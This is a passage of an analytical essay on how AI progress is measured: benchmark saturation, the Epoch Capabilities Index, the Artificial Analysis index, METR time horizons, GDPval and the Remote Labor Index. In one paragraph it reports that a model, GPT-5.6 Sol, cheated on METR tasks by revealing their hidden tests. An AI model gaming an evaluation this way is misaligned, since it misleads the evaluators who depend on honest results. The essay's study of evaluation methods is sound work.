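Lizka's example is the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. Its main set has 300 problems, so a jump of 20 percentage points means that a model has solved 60 more. This might reflect a real acceleration in mathematical ability, or the 60 problems might be similar and all require one skill that the model had lacked. Suppose a model learns one new skill every year. Most skills let it solve 15 more problems, but the one it learns in the third year lets it solve 60 more. Its yearly gains are 5, 5, 20 and 5 points, although it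 learned skills at a constant rate.

Someone would have to look at the problems to tell the two cases apart. In Lizka's view, the benchmark is then a collection of test cases and no longer a measuring instrument.

Even the order of models can be doubtful. FrontierMath has a separate set of especially difficult problems, and Lizka noticed that one model could do better on the main set while another did better on the difficult one. It isn't obvious which model is better at mathematics. Still, Lizka accepts that mixed benchmarks can rank models loosely and show when AI passes a milestone. Lizka objects to inferring speed-ups, slowdowns or a "fraction of the way" to some goal from the shape of the curve.

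Lizka is more comfortable with measures that estimate a real quantity, such as the length of task an AI can complete or the profit an agent makes. Averaging over many benchmarks may not help much, because they resemble one another. Twenty benchmarks showing the same trend might provide only about as much evidence as three independent observations.

Schools and employers mostly use the percentage of correct answers to rank people who took the same test. It may do this fairly well, but ranking needs only an ordinal scale. An exam board that wanted to know whether pupils were improving faster than they did ten years ago would have the same difficulty Lizka describes.

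### What gains on unseen tests can show

Designers still have good reason to replace saturated benchmarks. Keeping them would produce a false slowdown, and Ott and colleagues warn that the remaining gains on them increasingly come from tuning models to their quirks. Benchmarks also have a better record than their faults might suggest. Statisticians advised keeping test questions locked away, but machine-learning researchers published them and competed on them for years. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* says that benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did", and counts the deep-learning advances of the 2010s among their successes.

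When models do better on tasks that neither they nor their developers have seen, the simplest explanation is that they have improved. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public on version 3 and recorded the median number of moves among those who finished each level. With the adapter, GPT-6 needed fewer moves than that median on 96% of levels. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, called the model impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) but suspected it would do best where a computer can check the answers. ARC Prize concedes that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

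The yearly competition on version 2 gives further evidence, because its final scores come from hidden tasks and entrants have little computing power. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the leading entries, which ran an openly available language model on four graphics cards without internet access. Frieder attributes the result to many separate improvements in design and training. Memorised answers can't explain the 67-point rise, but some of the design and training work was preparation for this kind of puzzle, so the rise can't all count as progress in general reasoning.

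A fairer estimate of speed would use only models released after the designer had fixed the tasks, so that none of them had been used to filter the tasks, and would run them all on the same setup. The 55-point rise on version 3 between July and September meets both conditions but not a third, equal preparation, because developers had months to practise on the public games. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues could give 56 open models the same practice, but outsiders can't easily do that with models whose inner workings a company keeps private. They can at least test the same models on several new benchmarks and use statistical methods to try to place the results on one scale.

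## Indexes that combine existing benchmarks into one score

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index each combine results from many benchmarks into a single score per model. People choose the benchmarks for both indexes, but the ECI uses a statistical model to estimate how hard each benchmark is, while Artificial Analysis gives each one a fixed weight.

### Capability, difficulty and slope

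The ECI builds on item response theory, but treats a whole benchmark as if it were one exam question. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula

expected score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability (its ECI), *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The benchmark lifetimes in the previous section came from the same logistic curve, except that here each benchmark has its own slope.

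Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21.

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

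A rise in ECI from 140 to 150 corresponds to a gain of 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI. Someone who compared the raw scores might think AI had improved more than twice as much on ARC-AGI's puzzles as on WeirdML.

The slope also affects how much a benchmark contributes to a model's ECI. Near the middle of the curve, one ECI point corresponds to about 2 percentage points on WeirdML and 5 on ARC-AGI. If luck adds 5 percentage points to a model's score, an estimate based on WeirdML alone would be 2.5 ECI points too high, but one based on ARC-AGI alone would be only about one point too high. A steeper benchmark gives a more precise estimate, unless its scores are also noisier. Far from the middle, neither benchmark helps much in estimating capability, because models of very different capability all score close to 0% or 100%.

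### Linking tests through shared models

The method can compare models that were never run on the same test. Suppose model X is run only on an easy test, model Z only on a hard one, and model Y on both. If both tests have a slope of 1, a score of 20% puts a model 1.39 units below a test's difficulty, and a score of 80% puts it 1.39 units above. If X scores 20% on the easy test and Y scores 80%, Y is 2.77 units ahead of X. If Y then scores 20% on the hard test and Z scores 80%, Z is 2.77 units ahead of Y, and about 5.5 ahead of X.

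One shared model is enough to link the two tests only if their slopes are known. If the hard test had a slope of 2, Z would be only 1.39 units ahead of Y. Estimating that slope requires at least two models with scores on both tests, because the easy test is used to measure the capability gap that corresponds to the difference in their hard-test scores.

Mistakes in a shared model's scores affect every comparison that relies on that model. If Y's developer had trained it for the hard test and raised its score from 20% to 50%, the hard test would seem 1.39 units easier than it is, and Z would lose half its lead over Y. So training a model for a test can make later models look worse, as well as making that model look better.

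The formula depends only on the difference between capability and difficulty, multiplied by the slope. Expected scores therefore stay the same if 10 is added to every capability and difficulty, or if all of them are doubled and every slope is halved. Epoch AI fixes the scale's zero and unit by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, much as the freezing and boiling points of water fix the Celsius scale. These two scores have no uncertainty, and the interval around any other model's score shows the uncertainty in its position relative to them. A model at 150 isn't 15% more capable than one at 130, because the zero is arbitrary.

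### From least squares to a Bayesian fit

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the 2025 paper behind the index, fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Those scores cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, so many comparisons depend on links like the one through Y. The paper chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimized the squared gaps between expected and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. It fixed the scale with a benchmark instead of two models, giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-5 scored 2.65.

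The fit used no data on release dates or computing power, so the rise of about 0.55 units a year among the leading models is a result rather than an assumption of the method.

The current version is Bayesian. It starts from broad assumptions about the unknown quantities and works out which combinations of values are plausible given the scores. Epoch AI reports the average of the plausible values for each model, with a 90% interval. This version also allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others, and assumes less noise near 0% and 100%. If a benchmark's scores typically vary by 10 percentage points around an expected score of 50%, they vary by 6 points around 90% and 2 around 99%. A score 5 points below an expected 99% therefore counts for more than a score 5 points below an expected 50%, whereas the least-squares version weighted them equally.

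The intervals are too narrow for anyone who doubts the list of benchmarks or the logistic curve, because they don't include uncertainty about either. Epoch AI also notes that a model's score may shift slightly when new data arrive, even if that model has no new results, because the procedure fits all the data together.

### Which models and benchmarks qualify

A model gets an ECI score only if at least four of its benchmark scores fall between 10% and 90% after normalisation. Once it qualifies, all its scores count, including those outside that range. The rule excludes models whose scores carry little information, but it also means the index can rate strong models only if there are hard enough benchmarks. A model that scored 95% on twenty benchmarks wouldn't qualify until someone tested it on harder ones.

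Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. It also adds older benchmarks, using scores from developers' reports, to cover a wider range of difficulty. It leaves out leaderboards that use Elo ratings because the index's formula needs scores between 0 and 1.

Benchmarks must be unsaturated and widely used to be included, so the list depends on how well models already perform and which tests people choose to run. Developers may also report only their better results. Epoch AI tries to offset this by running some benchmarks itself and collecting scores from independent leaderboards, which publish both good and bad results.

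*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested for such bias by comparing recent benchmarks that leading developers had publicised with ones they had not. Models scored only 0.12 units higher on the publicised benchmarks, which is less than three months of progress at the average rate. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but with only nine benchmarks in one group and ten in the other, the comparison could easily have missed a modest bias.

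According to the paper, the results depend on which benchmarks are included, and the set is probably biased towards areas such as mathematics and reasoning. The paper tests how much the choice of benchmarks matters by dropping random groups of them and refitting the model 100 times. The median rate of progress was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as with the full set, and 95% of the rates were between 0.43 and 0.64.

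This shows that the trend doesn't depend on a few unusual benchmarks, but not whether it holds for kinds of work that the whole list neglects. If the list has too much mathematics, a random half of it usually will too.

The index can also measure different abilities at different levels. A model's ECI depends mostly on benchmarks whose difficulty is close to the model's ability. In the 2025 list, several of the older benchmarks test common sense or general knowledge, while many of the newer and harder ones test mathematics, programming or computer use. Being unusually good at mathematics will therefore raise a strong model's score more than a weak model's.

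Even at one level, a single number hides some differences. Claude models scored higher than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and lower on GeoBench, which tests the ability to tell where a photograph was taken. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. (Models with several dimensions of capability can represent such differences.)

### Splitting a benchmark in two

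Splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty and entering them separately would double its weight in the combined score, even though every model's answers stayed the same. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges this fault, which comes from using one average score per benchmark.

Suppose a model's result on a programming benchmark implies an ECI of 140 and its result on an equally steep mathematics benchmark implies 150. Together, the two results give an ECI of about 145. If the designer had published the mathematics benchmark as two smaller ones, the three results would give about 147.

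This resembles Bunch and Hellemans's 37 separate entries for space shuttle missions, because in both cases the way someone divides the material determines its weight. But extra shuttle entries always raise the count for their years, while an extra benchmark pulls the index towards its own result, which may be lower.

A subject can gain extra influence over the combined score without anyone deliberately splitting a benchmark. The 2025 list has at least four mathematics benchmarks: GSM8K, MATH Level 5, OTIS Mock AIME and FrontierMath. Mathematics has that much influence partly because its problems are easy to write and mark, and not because anyone decided how much it should count.

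The paper suggests using results on individual questions, which would make designers' grouping of them irrelevant. But many benchmarks don't publish those results, and if every question counted equally, the score would still depend on how many questions designers put in each benchmark. MMLU has about 16,000 questions and FrontierMath's main set has 300, so MMLU would supply more than fifty times as many.

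### Separate indexes for mathematics and software

Epoch AI also publishes versions of the ECI for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Its *Domain-specific ECI* warns that their slopes can't be compared to find out where AI is improving fastest.

For mathematics and software, the method keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability using only its scores in that domain. It then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, as in the general index. The gain between those two models is therefore always 20 points in each domain, regardless of how much their capabilities in it differ.

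Suppose that, on some true scale, mathematical ability rose by 40 units between the two anchors and software ability rose by 10. Both indexes would rise by 20 points. If mathematical ability then rose by another 20 units and software ability by another 5, both indexes would rise by another 10 points, so comparing them would not reveal that mathematical ability was improving four times as fast.

Undoing the rescaling would still not reveal how fast each domain is really improving. When scores on a mathematics benchmark rise quickly, the general fit can account for the rise with a steep slope rather than with faster growth in mathematical ability than in general ability. The domain index then uses the same slope.

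The domain indexes can still show changes in relative strength. If software in the example had improved by 10 units after GPT-5 instead of 5, its index would have risen by 20 points while mathematics rose by 10. The indexes also help describe a single model. If a model scores 160 in mathematics and 155 in general, it does as well at mathematics as expected of a model with a general score of 160, but less well elsewhere.

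### An index with weights set by hand

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine components in the current version, 5.0.1, grouped into four categories that each count for 25% of the score.

| Category | Component | What models do | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Tasks from business projects that last several weeks | 15% |
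| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Routine work across several business apps | 5% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Tasks based on long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 15% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks on a computer's command line | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific tasks on the command line | 15% |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | Physics problems | 10% |
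| General | AA-Omniscience | Factual questions (10% for accuracy, 5% for avoiding false answers) | 15% |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Hard questions testing reasoning and knowledge | 10% |

The weights are easy to understand and dispute. Raschka, who maintains an online gallery of language models, lists Mistral Large 4 at 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general questions. Equal weights give an overall score of 26, and the June 2026 category weights of 34%, 24%, 24% and 18% give 27. Someone who cared only about coding and science would average those two results and get 16, while someone who cared only about knowledge work and general questions would get 36.

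A component's influence depends on its stated weight and on how much its scores vary. If models range from 10% to 20% on a component with 15% of the weight, it can separate them by at most 1.5 index points. A component with 5% of the weight can separate them by up to 3 points if its scores range from 0% to 60%.

AA-Briefcase scores need an extra conversion step because they are Elo ratings, calculated from judges' comparisons of pairs of answers. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating, divides by 2,000, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. A gain of 85 Elo points, about the gap between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 in September, would add 0.6 points to the index. The index uses each model's rating from when the model joined, so adding new models doesn't change its total.

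### What a revision does to past scores

Artificial Analysis has released nine versions of the index in 2026, four of them in September. The June version (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gave the largest weight, 20%, to GDPval-AA, a test of professional work that was removed in October. Artificial Analysis has since replaced every component in the June version or switched it to a new set of tasks, except for AA-Omniscience, which had 12% of the weight in June and has been upgraded.

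Artificial Analysis has good reasons for changing its index. In September, it dropped the science benchmark GPQA Diamond because models had saturated it, and doubled the weight of privately held test material to 40% to make the index harder to game (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It had also delayed updates to keep the index stable during major model launches. The frequent changes help people choose a model today, but they make the index a poor record of progress.

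The change from version 3.0 to 4.0 in January shows why. Aigazine reported scores for three leading models on the old version, and The Decoder reported them on the new one.

| Model | Version 3.0 | Version 4.0 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 73 | 50 | −23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73 | 48 | −25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70 | 49 | −21 |

None of the models had become worse. VentureBeat described the change as a recalibration to restore headroom, but the change also moved Claude from three points behind Gemini to one point ahead. The three scores fell by different amounts, so no fixed adjustment can convert old scores into new ones.

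By August, Claude Opus 5 led the index with 63. A chart of the top score at each date would show AI falling from 73 in late 2025 to 50 in January, and still below its 2025 level by the summer. Smaller revisions also change scores. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), better grading slightly raised them in the August update.

Running every old model on each new version would solve this, but it takes time and money, and companies withdraw some models. Of the 87 models in Raschka's gallery that had a matching page on the Artificial Analysis site on 2 November, only 15 had a total for version 5.0. Raschka therefore stores the scores from each version separately. The ECI handles new benchmarks better, because old results stay in the calculation and models tested on both old and new benchmarks link the two.

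### How the logistic curve sets the size of a point

Epoch AI describes the ECI scale as linear, so in theory a 10-point gain should be equally "impressive" at 100 and at 140. That would make it an interval scale, which claims about acceleration require. But the size of the points depends heavily on the choice of the logistic curve.

Suppose the best models of four successive years score 20%, 50%, 80% and 94% on one benchmark. If the score follows a logistic curve as capability rises, the three yearly gains in capability are almost equal, so progress is steady. If the score instead rises in a straight line with capability until it reaches 100%, the gains are 30, 30 and 14 points, so progress slows sharply in the last year.

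*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fitted both a logistic curve and a straight line, cut off at 0% and 100%, to its full set of scores. The logistic curve explained 86.4% of the variation and the straight line explained 86.8%, so the data gave little reason to prefer either.

Having many benchmarks restricts the choice of curve. The same gain in capability may fall near the top of an easy benchmark's curve and in the middle of a harder one's, and the wrong curve would give different sizes for that gain on the two benchmarks. But this check assumes that the curves for all benchmarks have the same shape and differ only in position and steepness. It isn't clear why that should be true of tasks as different as locating photographs and repairing software.

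Without that assumption, the scores can't fix the units. For example, if three models have ECIs of 130, 140 and 150, replacing each ECI *C* with 2^((*C* − 130)/10) puts them at 1, 2 and 4. The two gains were equal, but now the second is twice as large as the first. If someone redraws each benchmark's curve to match, every expected score stays the same. Any other change that preserves the order would work too, as with the reading scores that Bond and Lang rescaled, so more benchmark scores could never show which version is right.

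A defender of the ECI can reasonably prefer the logistic scale because a single curve for every benchmark is the simplest assumption, and the doubling scale would need curves that are all lopsided in the same direction. This also suggests that small departures from the logistic shape wouldn't change the overall rise in capability, though they might create or remove a modest acceleration.

Two tests would show how fragile a trend is. The first is to refit the index several times, each time with a different curve shape shared by all benchmarks. The second is to score each model using only benchmarks that existed before it. If an acceleration disappeared in either test, that would be strong evidence against it. Surviving both would be weaker evidence for it, because each refit would still assume that all benchmarks have the same curve shape.

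People's impressions don't resolve the question either. On the 2025 scale, GPT-4 scored about 0.6 units above GPT-3, and GPT-5 scored about 1.0 above GPT-4, although many people were more impressed by the earlier step. The paper suggests that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the later step feel smaller, or that the estimates for early models are unreliable. The units also may not correspond to what impresses people.

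Tying the index to hours of work gives its points a meaning, but doesn't settle whether to measure the speed of progress in points or hours. When the ECI launched, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling in the length of software tasks AI could complete. A steady rise of 10 points a year would then mean that task length quadrupled every year, so the same progress would be linear in points but exponential in hours.

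The index therefore can't establish by itself that progress accelerated. That includes the acceleration the paper dates to April 2024, which it found with a method that gave false alarms in 38% of simulations without any acceleration. Other uses of the index don't depend on the size of a point. For example, people can still use it to predict how a model would do on a benchmark it hasn't taken, because redrawing the curves doesn't change the expected scores.

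Comparisons that use only the models' ranking and release dates would also be the same on the doubling scale. For example, Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after March 2023, and that the second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. But the lengths of these leads depend on when companies release their models, so they reflect competition as well as the speed of research.

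The same method could measure how many months openly available models take to match the best private ones, though the answer could still change with a different list of benchmarks. Epoch AI cites some evidence that developers of open models tune them to benchmarks more aggressively. If so, the true delay is longer than the index shows.

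## Suites of tasks sampled and timed to measure work

An hour of work is easier to understand than a point on Epoch AI's ECI, so some researchers measure AI with tasks that people have been timed doing, or with tasks sampled from a defined population of jobs.

METR's time horizon is the best-known of these measures. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed the measure and found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

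METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, and that AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. The name misleads people into thinking it measures how long an AI can work alone.

### From human minutes to a horizon

METR's tasks come from three sets, which cover different lengths. The counts below are for version 1.1, from January 2026.

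| Set | Tasks | What they involve | Time people need |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | Single steps of software work | 1 to 30 seconds |
| HCAST | 157 | Software, machine learning and cybersecurity | A minute to about 30 hours |
| RE-Bench | 5 | Machine-learning research | About 8 hours |

For most tasks, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to work as fast as they can, with the same instructions and tools as the AI. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so one hour and four hours give two hours. If it has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task. These professionals have no background knowledge of the project, so a two-hour task would take a new employee two hours, but someone who already knew the code would be quicker.

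The AI then attempts every task several times, and each attempt passes or fails. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the curve fitted to each model's results, which is equivalent to

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and *β* is the slope. This is the same logistic curve as in the ECI, except that a task's difficulty is the logarithm of its human time, which METR measures separately from the AI results. A model with a horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 1 has an 80% chance on a 3-hour task and a 20% chance on a 48-hour one. With the same horizon but a slope of 0.6, it has an 80% chance on a task of about 1 hour 10 minutes.

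Similar tasks belong to one family, and each task's weight is one divided by the square root of the family's size. Splitting one task into four variants doubles its total weight instead of quadrupling it. This weighting reduces the fault that the ECI has when someone splits a benchmark, but doesn't remove it.

A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks close in length to its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

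### A new list and a faster trend

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR reports that it added 73 tasks to its task list, removed 15 and changed 53 others, mostly to include harder tasks and repair faulty ones.

| | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Those with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
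| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The two figures for the period since 2019 agree partly because version 1.1 reused the old estimates for the three earliest models. For the period since 2023, each version has its own estimates. A doubling time of 165 days means that horizons grew 4.6-fold a year, and one of 131 days means they grew 6.9-fold.

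The effect on individual models was larger. On the old list, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 8.5 minutes and GPT-5 had one of 138 minutes, 16 times as long. On the new list, their horizons were 3.6 and 214 minutes, a 59-fold difference. The change of list therefore widened the gap between them from about four doublings to about six. Some of this is noise, and METR also changed the software that runs the tests, but it found that the software had only a small effect.

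METR attributed the faster trend to a slightly different distribution of difficulty among the new tasks, which it called a natural result of updating the pool "without having a rigid selection criteria". It had no sampling frame, meaning a defined population of tasks to sample from. Its tasks had to be self-contained, clearly specified and automatically gradable, and to require skills used in software engineering or research, but a great many different lists of tasks would meet those conditions.

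METR doesn't measure every leading model. In May 2026 it had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, and it warns against treating its results as a complete record.

### Running out of long tasks

By early 2026, the leading models were solving most of the suite. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* counts 19 software engineering tasks that would take people more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

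METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, but Understanding AI noted a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours and quoted METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". Opus 4.6 reliably failed so few of the tasks that the data hardly showed at what task length its success rate dropped below half.

When a model's horizon is close to the length of the suite's longest tasks, the estimate also depends on results that should not matter, such as failures on very easy tasks. Opus 4.6 failed a few of these. When METR edited the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The failures had made the fitted curve slope gently, which kept it above 50% for longer. Without them, the curve could stay high and then drop steeply. The 80% horizon almost doubled, so the edit made the model look more reliable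 but less capable of long tasks.

Leaving out the 34 tasks that METR has published cut Opus 4.6's time horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from removing the RE-Bench tasks, on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR thought the most likely explanation was that the model is good at this kind of optimisation problem. A handful of tasks can therefore change the result by 40% even if the model wasn't trained on them.

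In May, METR marked all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still couldn't put an upper limit on the model's abilities. It judged the model to be roughly on trend, relying partly on information from Anthropic.

GPT-5.6 Sol caused a different problem the same month. METR (2026) found that the model's time horizon depended heavily on how evaluators detected and treated cheating, such as submitting code that revealed a task's hidden tests. Evaluators can count such an attempt as a failure, because the model didn't do the work, or exclude it. Excluding it assumes that, without cheating, the model would have done about as well on that task as on the others.

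METR replaced the suite in November, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported new results. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months, or roughly 110 days. Progress therefore appears to have sped up when compared with the doubling time of 131 days since 2023, but slowed down when compared with the 89 days since 2024.

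The new suite can measure models that were too capable for the old one. But the human times for its longest tasks are estimates, as they were for 26 of the 31 longest tasks in version 1.1, because few people will spend several weeks on a test. The full title of Kinniment and colleagues' report adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

### How much the human times matter

The human times are rough. METR calculated that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. The longest times are more likely than others to be overestimates, because overestimating a task's length can place it among the longest. This probably makes the best models' 50% horizons too long. When METR tried to correct for this, the horizons fell by about 30%, though it couldn't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

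Errors like these affect the doubling time of the horizons much less than the horizons themselves. If every task took twice as long as METR thought, every model's horizon would double and the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. Taking account of people who tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3.

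The reanalysis couldn't test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would change the trend. If METR did, the times listed for long tasks are too short compared with those for short tasks. An average professional might need 1 hour for a task listed at 1 hour, but 20 hours for one listed at 10. A model that moved from the first task to the second would then have improved 20-fold instead of 10-fold, and METR would have underestimated the pace.

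### Does twice the time mean twice the ability?

As with the ECI, the length of tasks that models complete can grow exponentially while their scores rise steadily. Suppose a suite has ten tasks that take people 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512 minutes, and that each model solves every task up to some length and none beyond it. If the best model solves five tasks one year, six the next and seven the year after, the top score rises from 50% to 60% to 70%, while the length of the longest task solved doubles each year, from 16 minutes to 32 to 64.

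In METR's results, the time horizon grows roughly exponentially with the raw score, doubling with about every 6 extra percentage points of tasks solved. Whether AI progress is exponential therefore depends on whether minutes or steps of difficulty are the better unit.

There is a case for measuring progress in steps of difficulty, because the time a person needs seems to grow exponentially as a task gets harder for them. Most adults can answer a multiplication question in a second or two, but would need weeks with a textbook to answer a question from a doctoral mathematics exam. A good student might finish the exam question in an hour, but few people would conclude that the student is hundreds of times better at mathematics. In psychologists' models of response times, a difference in ability similarly multiplies the time instead of adding to it. If this is right, a model that improves at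 a constant rate will have an exponentially growing horizon because of how people's working time depends on difficulty.

Taking minutes literally as units of ability also leads to strange conclusions. METR's horizons for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were 293 and 719 minutes. The difference is 426 minutes, so the step between two versions released less than three months apart would be a bigger advance than everything in AI up to and including Opus 4.5. In doublings, the step is 1.3, about a fifth of the distance from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5. (The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, and the low end of its interval is barely above the figure for Opus 4.5. But any exponential series with large enough steps gives the same result.)

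Time is a meaningful unit of work even if it is a poor unit of ability. A client with a 12-hour job cares whether an AI can do 12-hour jobs, even if that AI is only slightly more capable than one that can do only 5-hour jobs. METR's finding that AI success is related to how long tasks take people was also not true by definition. If the two had been unrelated, no curve of this kind would have fitted the data.

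Each doubling of task length may not be an equal step in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. It does for most task lengths, but it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Time horizons would have grown quickly through the 2-to-30-minute range even if AI was improving steadily, which matters for interpreting the apparent speed-up after 2024.

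### Horizons for other kinds of work

In 2025 METR compared software with other domains, using existing benchmarks and rougher estimates of how long the tasks take people. Time horizons for science questions, competition mathematics and programming were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

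A difference in level matters less than it seems if both horizons grow at the same rate. If two horizons double every four months and one is 64 times as long as the other, the shorter one is six doublings, or two years, behind. If their growth rates differ, the gap keeps widening. Self-driving is therefore stronger evidence than computer use against treating METR's software trend as the pace of AI in general.

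All of these domains had answers that someone could check fairly easily. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests scored it. Its November update included some work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

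Data from inside AI companies support the same conclusion. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons for real work at OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons predicted from the same models' ECI scores. At 80% success, the predictions were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated trend. But the predictions convert ECI scores into horizons far beyond the range where METR had reliable data, so part of the gap may come from the conversion.

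### Tasks from occupations and freelance projects

Two suites from autumn 2025 start from a sampling frame. OpenAI built GDPval from the US economy, while Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety built the Remote Labor Index from projects freelancers had completed for pay.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling frame | 44 mostly digital occupations in nine large sectors | Freelance work in 23 categories of the platform Upwork |
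| Size | 1,320 tasks, 220 of them public | 240 projects |
| Human time | About 7 hours on average | 11.5 hours (median), 29 hours (mean) |
| Test of success | Experts rate the AI's work as good as or better than a professional's | Evaluators think a reasonable client would accept the AI's work |
| Best first result | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (the agent Manus) |
| GPT-5 | 38.8% | 1.7% |

For GDPval, OpenAI chose the sectors that contribute most to US output and, within each, the mostly digital occupations whose workers together earn the most. Experienced professionals wrote tasks based on their own work. Every occupation has 30 tasks, so concierges count as much as software developers, whatever their share of the economy. OpenAI left out manual work and tasks that depend on conversations with colleagues or on proprietary software. The AI gets one attempt, with the necessary files and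 a full description of what to produce.

The Remote Labor Index left out projects that involve teamwork, physical work or discussions with the client, and projects whose results take a long time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. Much of the remaining work was in design, animation, architecture, audio and games.

Project length explains little of the difference between the two results. METR's curve for GPT-5, with a horizon of 214 minutes and a slope between 0.6 and 1, predicts a success rate of 34% to 40% on a 7-hour task, which happens to be close to its GDPval score. It predicts 24% to 33% for an 11.5-hour task and 11% to 22% for a 29-hour one. Both ranges are far above the other result of 1.7%.

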